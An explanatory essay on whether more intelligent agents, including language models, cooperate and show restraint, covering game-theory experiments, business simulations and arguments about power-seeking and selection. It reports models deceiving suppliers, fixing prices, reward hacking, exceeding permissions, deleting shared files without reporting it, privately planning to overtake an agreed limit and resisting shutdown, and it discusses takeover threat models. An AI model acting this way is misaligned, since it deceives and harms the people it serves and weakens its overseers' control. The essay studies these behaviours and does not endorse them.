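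The macaques are a good example of animals becoming skilled at exploiting a resource without developing restraint. They are weaker evidence that selection acts against intelligence, because if the shellfish ran out, the macaques would lose one use for their abilities and might find others. Arold calls the capuchin example anecdotal, and it doesn't show that cleverer capuchins die more often than less clever ones. His explanation for the rarity of high intelligence also competes with simpler ones, such as the energy that large brains use.

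### Strategy or goodwill?

An agent that never cooperated could still be excellent at solving problems alone and at getting what it wanted from others by force or fraud. Cooperation is therefore not part of intelligence in the way that predicting the effects of one's actions probably is. Conditional cooperation looks more like a usual result of intelligence, at least among agents that expect to meet again and can't overpower each other. Among such agents, it serves almost any goal that needs a partner's help.

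Goodwill towards others is a separate trait from intelligence. Proto and colleagues also sorted some of their students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10% more in the first round, but the difference was small by the end. The groups sorted by intelligence started with similar cooperation rates, which diverged as the high scorers learned which choices paid more.

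When an agent can gain by cheating, thinking can make it less cooperative. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) describes a model in which selection favours either agents that defect without ever deliberating or agents that cooperate by habit and deliberate to work out when they would gain by defecting.

Restraint, too, sometimes requires more than foresight. A herder who owns a whole pasture has a selfish reason to keep the herd small and needs only the foresight to see it. If ten herders share the pasture, each needs a rule that binds the other nine, or has to care what happens to them.

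## Do more capable AI systems cooperate and hold back more?

Researchers can also use AI systems to test whether more competent agents cooperate more and show more restraint. They can have a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same game hundreds of times. With some models they can also switch extended reasoning on or off, which they can't do with a person.

### Models that reason before they choose

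*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game with four players. Each player keeps its points or gives them to a common project, which doubles them and divides the result equally among the four. A player that gives 100 points gets only 50 back from its own gift, but if all four give 100, each gets 200 back.

OpenAI's GPT-4o gave in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when the researchers had it work through 15 reasoning steps first. They also compared models that answer directly with models from the same developers that reason at length:

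| Models compared | Gave without long reasoning | Gave with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than how long they reason, so the experiment with GPT-4o alone is better evidence that reasoning caused the change. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself in that experiment, and in one trial they included "ensure self-interest", which may have affected the result. Claude's giving hardly changed, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

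Keeping the points is the better choice for a player that meets the others once and cares only about its own total. Repeated play is a harder test because cooperating can then earn a player more. In ten-round games where the models knew only that future interactions were uncertain, groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. Extortionate strategies in the prisoner's dilemma similarly outscore their partners but do badly against each other.

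Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game. In each round, each agent joined either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another or one whose members could not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally among that group's members.

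Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.7, and the reasoning model o1-mini only 5.4. GPT-4o also earned more than o1-mini, 48.1 tokens per round compared with 39.8. So o1-mini did worse if the aim was to earn tokens, but the prompts were deliberately written without an aim.

More reasoning sometimes led to larger contributions. When the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. At the highest setting, which they ran only once, it earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Contributions of 12.6 tokens should have brought each agent about 47.5, so punishment apparently reduced earnings by more than ten tokens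 per agent.

### Do newer models repeat the pattern?

Newer models don't consistently cooperate less when they reason. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the ten games about cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without extended reasoning differed by only half a percentage point.

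A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation did. Over time, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both developers were presumably making their models more capable, so capability can't easily explain both trends.

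Larger models from the same developer tended to cooperate more. The Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and Anthropic's larger models about 70%. But this comparison is weak because the two groups faced different opponents. The smaller models mostly played other language models, while the larger ones played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do.

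Newer models have done better at sustaining shared resources in simulations. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, agents share resources such as a fishing ground. Smaller models used up the resource despite good intentions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that five newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, sustained a shared resource in every run when all the agents had equal power. The two simulations differ, so the newer one may be easier. In a 2024 donor game by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, agents decided how much to give one another, and various social norms emerged over simulated generations.

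Models don't necessarily cooperate the way people do. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model in the prisoner's dilemma either cooperated far more than the 20% to 50% that studies of people report or didn't cooperate at all. People's contributions to a public good usually decline over repeated rounds, but seven of 11 models contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one contributed less. When the models could punish one another, contributions fell furthest among those that spent the most on punishment.

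### Wording, familiar games and training

Some of these differences may come from the prompts. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) argues this for a commons game and a public goods game. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried other payoffs and a story-like prompt with Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, the contrast between the two models largely remained, so wording is less likely to explain their result, at least for those two models.

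Models may also have learned the games from their training data. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, with the argument that defecting always yields a higher payoff. Affonso replaced the names of the options with random letters, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, agents whose cooperation collapsed appealed to game-theoretic equilibrium much more often than cooperative agents did. The agents that appealed to it may have been repeating a standard answer instead of working out what would happen in a game with sanctions.

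AI models can cooperate without considering whether it helps anyone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which models contributed as much to a public good when it returned nothing as when it returned something. An agent trying to help itself or its group would have stopped contributing.

*Social Priors* (2026) provides the best evidence that training matters. In its experiment, models were trained on different descriptions of AI users and then placed in a fishing simulation. Groups with prosocial training sustained the fish much longer than groups with antisocial training. Groups of ordinary agents could last the full 12 months, but no group with four ordinary agents and one antisocial agent did.

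One such agent caught 30 tons in the first month while the others caught 10 each. When they objected, it agreed to a limit of 10. It then privately planned to take 12, because such a small excess would look like a mistake. The plan required some understanding of how the others would react, so poor social skill alone doesn't explain the agent's lack of restraint.

### Competing businesses

In the games above, researchers decide what counts as cooperation. A business simulation gives models more ways to succeed. Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports these average final balances:

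| Model | Alone | In the arena | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Made up past prices and misrepresented agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four arena games. The models did not collude. All three deceived suppliers, so deception alone can't explain why GPT-6 Sol won. It also earned the most when each model played without rivals, which suggests it was better at running the business.

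Earlier contests turned out differently. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, then the top earner in the solo test, formed a cartel to fix prices in the arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped seeking power and negotiating deceptively, but that the later Claude Fable 5 resumed both. Fable 5 was also the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This conduct declined and then returned in models from one developer, which suggests that it doesn't depend mainly on capability.

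Real customers are harder to win. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a later test in which Andon Labs gave three models $1,000 for each of 15 real online businesses. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, but it had spent very little and made no sales.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

A price cartel is a form of cooperation, because each seller gives up the chance to undercut the other. Suppose two vending machines sell the same drink, which costs $1 to stock. Each day 100 customers buy from the cheaper machine, or split equally between the two if the prices match.

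- If both machines charge $3, each makes $100.
- If both charge $2.50, each makes $75.
- If one charges $2.50 and the other $3, the cheaper one makes $150 and the other nothing.

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation raises their combined profit by $50 a day, and customers pay the whole $50. A study that scored only the sellers' choices would count the cartel as successful cooperation.

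Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. This made it a bad partner to the other sellers, but its customers paid less. A model's record of keeping agreements with other sellers is therefore a poor guide to how it treats people.

Agents that share work can also spread misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking here means cheating to pass an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although agents working alone rarely did. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those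 that had seen an empty record.

Sharing solutions normally helps a team, but in this case it spread a habit that harmed whoever set the task. Restraint towards people therefore needs to be tested separately from cooperation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases outside experiments in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions.

### How often do agents cheat?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents built on 20 different models cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't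 report the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table could be due to chance, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large for that.

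Capability may explain part of that gap. Some of the strongest models have the lowest cheating rates, and an agent that can do a task properly has less reason to cheat. But earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no link between capability and cheating, and CyberScoop reported that the researchers attributed the behaviour to training and alignment methods. The figures in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* show no clear trend across three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%.

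The next OpenAI model showed a much sharper change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Both models scored 61 on a general index of ability in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which suggests that training, rather than greater ability, was the main cause. However, GPT-6 Astra was clearly stronger on some other benchmarks.

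A good result on one test of restraint may not carry over to another. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one such test, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, with some safeguards off, Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than Sol.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The models were equally capable under all three prompts, so most of this cheating was not due to an inability to follow the rules. But prompting was unreliable, since four models cheated more when told not to.

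### Is cooperation part of a model's intelligence?

If cooperation were part of intelligence, we would expect models that rarely cooperate to be worse at most other things. Affonso's results don't fit that prediction well, because all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination while their cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48. These games measure only a narrow range of abilities, but the drop in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano would still count as a loss of intelligence under a definition that included cooperation, whatever else the newer model could do.

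Conditional cooperation has more support as a usual result of intelligence. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5% after its partner had defected. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 78% and 3%. Both models could therefore gain from a willing partner without letting an unwilling one exploit them. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated, which is a poor strategy for earning points with a partner that reciprocates.

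The models also differed in the last round. They knew that each game had ten rounds, so a player that cared only about its own points had no reason to cooperate in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, citing fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning. Affonso suggests Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or may simply not have applied the reasoning that favours defecting at the end. The first nine rounds alone would not have shown which model would stop cooperating once it had nothing more to gain.

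## Does almost any goal give an intelligent agent reason to seek advantage over others?

Advantage over others can be a means to another goal, just as a player that cooperates until the last round of a game and then stops was probably cooperating only to earn points. An agent with no wish to dominate anyone might still want money, influence or control because they would help it do something else. If they help with almost any goal, even an agent built for a harmless task has some reason to seek them.

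### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes a robot that wants only to play chess. It couldn't play if someone turned it off and would play less if someone changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro predicts that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

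The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposes that some things would help with a wide range of final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples include survival, resources, better technology and keeping one's present goals.

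Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading. People fill out tax returns because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it. An agent could care about its own survival in the same way, without valuing it for its own sake.

There are exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt a new final goal of honouring its commitments so that partners will trust it, much as Gauthier's agents become disposed to keep agreements. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that rationality never requires an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. But a chess robot deciding whether to accept a new goal still has the goal of playing chess,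 and can foresee that the change would mean less chess. That seems to give it a reason to refuse, even if accepting would not be irrational.

### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Bostrom's companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. A brilliant planner might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows minor exceptions, such as a very simple system that may be unable to hold a very complicated goal.

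Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still plan extremely well. Similarly, an agent might be superb at planning without fully understanding morality, even if anyone who did understand it would want to act on it. Such an agent wouldn't count as intelligent under Sternberg's definition of adaptive intelligence, which includes preserving what others need, but it would be just as capable.

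The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which goals people are likely to give an AI system. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow mentions the natural thought that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some arbitrary thing. The thesis is therefore a good reply to anyone who expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to be good automatically, but it gives us little reason to expect a machine with bizarre goals.

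### Is dominance only an evolved drive?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI systems have no reason to want to take over. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* says that AI never had to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. According to Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*, they also hold that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that people both reason and want to dominate because natural selection, which is competitive, produced both traits.

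This is a good answer to the assumption that a clever machine must be ambitious because clever primates often are, and it fits the evidence that competence and goodwill vary separately in people. But it doesn't answer Bostrom, who agrees that intelligence doesn't supply goals and warns against attributing human motives to machines. The chess robot, which has no survival instinct, resists shutdown because it can't play chess when it is turned off, as *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains.

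An animal with an inherited drive for status may keep seeking it even when it brings nothing else, whereas an agent that wants control only as a means should lose interest once control stops helping it reach its goal. Zador, LeCun and Pinker give a reason to doubt that AI systems have an inherited drive of this kind, but not to doubt that they would want control as a means. Selection among AI systems could also produce something like the inherited drive, but that is a separate argument.

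### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the instrumental argument into mathematics. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from then on, taken over many possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (V(s) − R(s))

- γ is the agent's discount factor.
- R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't affect it.
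- V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would earn from s if it acted as well as possible.
- The first factor converts the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, where the agent must stay forever. The right path leads to a junction where it can choose any of three end states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so going right is best three times in four. The right path also gives the agent more power, in the sense that the best available reward averages 0.75 on the right and 0.5 on the left.

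The result doesn't depend on that way of drawing rewards. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, and the largest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues prove more general versions of this, in which "most" goals means most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states.

If the single end state is being switched off, most goals in this sense favour staying on. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who stays alive can end up in far more places than one who dies, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding the ghosts, even if those rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

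This depends on the agent's patience. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would compare only the left end state with the junction, and each would be better half the time.

The theorems also rest on several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent acts optimally.
- Its goal is a reward attached to each state.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, with different states in the same arrangement.
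- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. The original paper only conjectures that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

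### How much do the theorems prove?

Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that having something would help an agent achieve its goals, and that the agent should try to get it. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but it doesn't follow that most people should try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and develop better technology on the way.

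Gallow then imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires. In any one-off choice between two options, each is equally likely to be better for the agent. When there are more options or several stages, he finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose what leaves less to chance, to make choices that allow more choices later, and, in many situations, to keep its present desires.

The third tendency fits the example of the fork, but it differs from a wish to survive. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow also stresses that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000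 than 456,034, but will almost certainly pick neither.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that to show AI systems threaten humanity, one must show that they would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower people. Showing that power is useful, or even that agents sometimes pursue it, isn't enough. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. Turner and colleagues define power only as the ability to reach one's goals, and an agent could use that ability to save the whales.

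Thorstad also argues that counting options leads to implausible conclusions. Suppose we replace the single end state on the left with "Dreamland", a hundred connected states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. If we draw rewards at random as before, the best of the 103 end states is in Dreamland 97% of the time. Designers could then make most agents harmless just by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognize that the hundred states are much alike, we can predict little about its choices from the number of states, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

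Another objection is that the agent may not easily have had the rearranged goals. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that he isn't one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to rearrange his values that favor crime, without making him more likely to commit one.

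These objections show that we can't use the theorems to predict what a trained AI system will want. They are much weaker against Omohundro's original argument, which starts from one particular goal, playing chess, instead of random goals, and works out what would help achieve it. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that even this kind of reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and finds two leading accounts inadequate.

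Thorstad is less convincing on whether trained systems will weigh other values as people do. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about an imagined case is weak evidence of how it will act as an agent. Many of the models that cheated in Gray Swan's tests could probably have explained why cheating was wrong.

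In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a modest version of the thesis. On this account, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position also extends the agent's control in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it.

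Most real choices involve a trade-off, however, so the agent's goals matter. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others with a sixth each.

| | Rule one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
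| Hard-to-please agent: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Neither kind of power is greater for every agent. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The most important exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. It would tempt almost any agent, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. The thesis is therefore more worrying if one AI system could gain overwhelming control than if many people and systems limit one another's power.

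### When is advantage over others the best means?

Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

Suppose two agents share 100 hours of computing time a day, and every hour is equally useful to each. If they split the time evenly, each gets 50 hours. Either could instead try to seize all of it, which would use up the equivalent of 10 hours whether or not it succeeded. If its chance of winning is p, and it gets nothing if it loses, the attempt yields 100p − 10 hours on average, which is more than 50 only if p is above 60%.

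Now suppose the agents specialise and trade their results, so that each achieves as much as it could in 80 hours alone. A winner would have all 100 hours but no partner, so attacking is better only if p is above 90%. But if the winner could run a copy of itself that did the partner's work equally well, it would get both shares, worth 160 hours of working alone.

| Situation | Worth of peace to each | Worth of winning, before the cost | Chance of winning needed |
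|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed resource | 50 | 100 | 60% |
| Trade with a partner it can't replace | 80 | 100 | 90% |
| Trade with a partner it can replace | 80 | 160 | 56% |

Trade therefore protects the weaker side mainly while the stronger side needs it. An agent whose goal requires only 40 hours a day has nothing to gain by attacking in any of these cases. If the agents expect to deal with each other or with third parties again, restraint may be worth more than the table shows.

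Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes a similar point about AI systems that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. The lower such a system's chance of winning a conflict, the less reason it has to start one. This is reassuring about systems of middling power, but it also means that a system's good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it would behave if it became strong.

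### Intelligence and power

An agent's chance of winning depends on more than its intelligence. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that a country's average test score is more closely linked to its success than a person's score is to theirs. Rich countries also have better schools, so wealth may explain part of that link. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI system will outwit everyone.

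A reader replied that an AI system could make thousands of nearly identical copies of itself with the same goals, and that these might coordinate far better than thousands of people. This is a fair reply, but the outcome would then depend on how much computing power the system controls, which people could limit. Authority is also harder to copy than skill. A thousand copies of a brilliant strategist would still need someone to give them money, access or legal rights, unless they could take these by force or deception.

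### Do AI models behave this way?

Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* presents resistance to shutdown by OpenAI's o1, an older model, as an early case of what Omohundro predicted. The behaviour fits the prediction, but a model might also resist because its training text contains many stories about machines that do. A better test would compare how much a model resists shutdown during a task and after finishing it. An agent that wants to stay on only as a means to completing the task should resist more while the task is unfinished.

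In the vending contests, some models formed cartels to make more money, which is a clearer case of seeking influence as a means. But other models in those contests did not, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed sharply in how often they exceeded their permissions despite similar general ability. So a model with a reason to seek advantage won't necessarily act on it, and training can probably outweigh that reason. In most of these cases, the models were also taking something that would help with their current task, which is weaker evidence that a model would build up money or access for later use, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

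## Are AI systems subject to natural selection, and would it make them selfish?

An AI system might also come to seek advantage without working out that advantage would help it. If systems that gain money, users or influence are copied more than others, the traits that helped them will spread, regardless of the systems' goals. Even bare RNA molecules can undergo selection, so software could too. It is much less clear that selection would make AI systems selfish.

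### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the best-known case that it would. In outline, the argument runs:

1. AI systems vary. Different developers and users will have systems with different goals, abilities and limits on what they may do.
2. Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy them, modify them, or reuse their designs and training data.
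3. Some systems spread more than others, because people adopt and imitate the ones that work best.
4. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will hand more decisions to AI systems and drop safeguards that slow them down. Success in competition will then shape AI systems more than their designers' intentions do.
5. Selection of this kind usually favours selfish traits, so the most influential systems will tend to be selfish.

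Web browsers already compete in this way. When Internet Explorer became slow and unreliable, people left it for Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the same foundation as Chrome. AI systems could change much faster than browsers, since many generations could pass in the time it takes a person to grow up.

By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the behaviour is intentional. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, but they needn't intend to leave more descendants. An AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in the same sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies the word to systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. This definition is so broad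 that some "selfish" systems would just be useful products with side effects. But Hendrycks also predicts deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, which are selfish in the everyday sense.

In the most persuasive example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it is unlikely to be detected. If the second agent earns more, other companies will copy it.

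Animals evolve to help one another, mostly when they help relatives or can expect favours in return. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from AI systems more capable than humans. The situation resembles the earlier case of trade with a replaceable partner, where the stronger side loses little by attacking.

### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection, which are variation, heredity and differing reproduction. They point out that dog breeding meets them too, but the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and people often kill dogs that attack them or prevent those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of using two meanings of "natural selection".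 The minimal meaning, which includes breeding, makes it easy to show that AI systems undergo selection, but the prediction of selfishness depends on a narrower meaning, in which nobody guides the process.

To separate the two, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space". Instead of asking whether a process is Darwinian, one can ask how Darwinian it is along several dimensions:

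- how accurately copying preserves traits
- whether small changes usually have small effects
- whether success depends on an individual's own traits or on luck
- whether traits come from a few parents or from many sources.

AI development differs from animal evolution in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from one another and make large, planned changes. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with foresight choose what to copy. For example, OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed with other models.

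A population is domesticated, in their sense, if people control its reproduction. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since some people breed dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

How well selective breeding works against Hendrycks's rule-breaking agent depends on how often people catch it. Suppose such agents start as 1% of all agents and would leave 5% more copies per round than law-abiding ones, but owners detect and delete some of them each round before they are copied.

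| Share of rule-breakers caught per round | Growth relative to law-abiding agents | Share of all agents after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 1.05 | 57% |
| 3% | × 1.02 | 6% |
| 10% | × 0.95 | Less than 0.01% |

Rule-breaking dies out if owners catch more than about 4.8% of the rule-breaking agents each round, and spreads if they catch fewer. Breeding can therefore overcome the commercial advantage of breaking rules even when detection is poor. But an agent that is better at hiding could let rule-breaking spread under the same rules.

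Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that an intelligent system would recognise the selection criteria and pretend to be docile. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, which makes the argument circular. This reply isn't convincing, because selection can act on a trait however it first arose. If training produces even a few deceptive systems by accident, selection can make them more common.

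Their stronger reply is that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The record so far shows no steady trend either way. In the Vending-Bench tests, deceptive negotiation almost disappeared in one Claude model and returned in a later one.

### Does a market breed its products?

The AI industry has no single breeder, and competition can produce results that none of the competitors wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer this concern by pointing to other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

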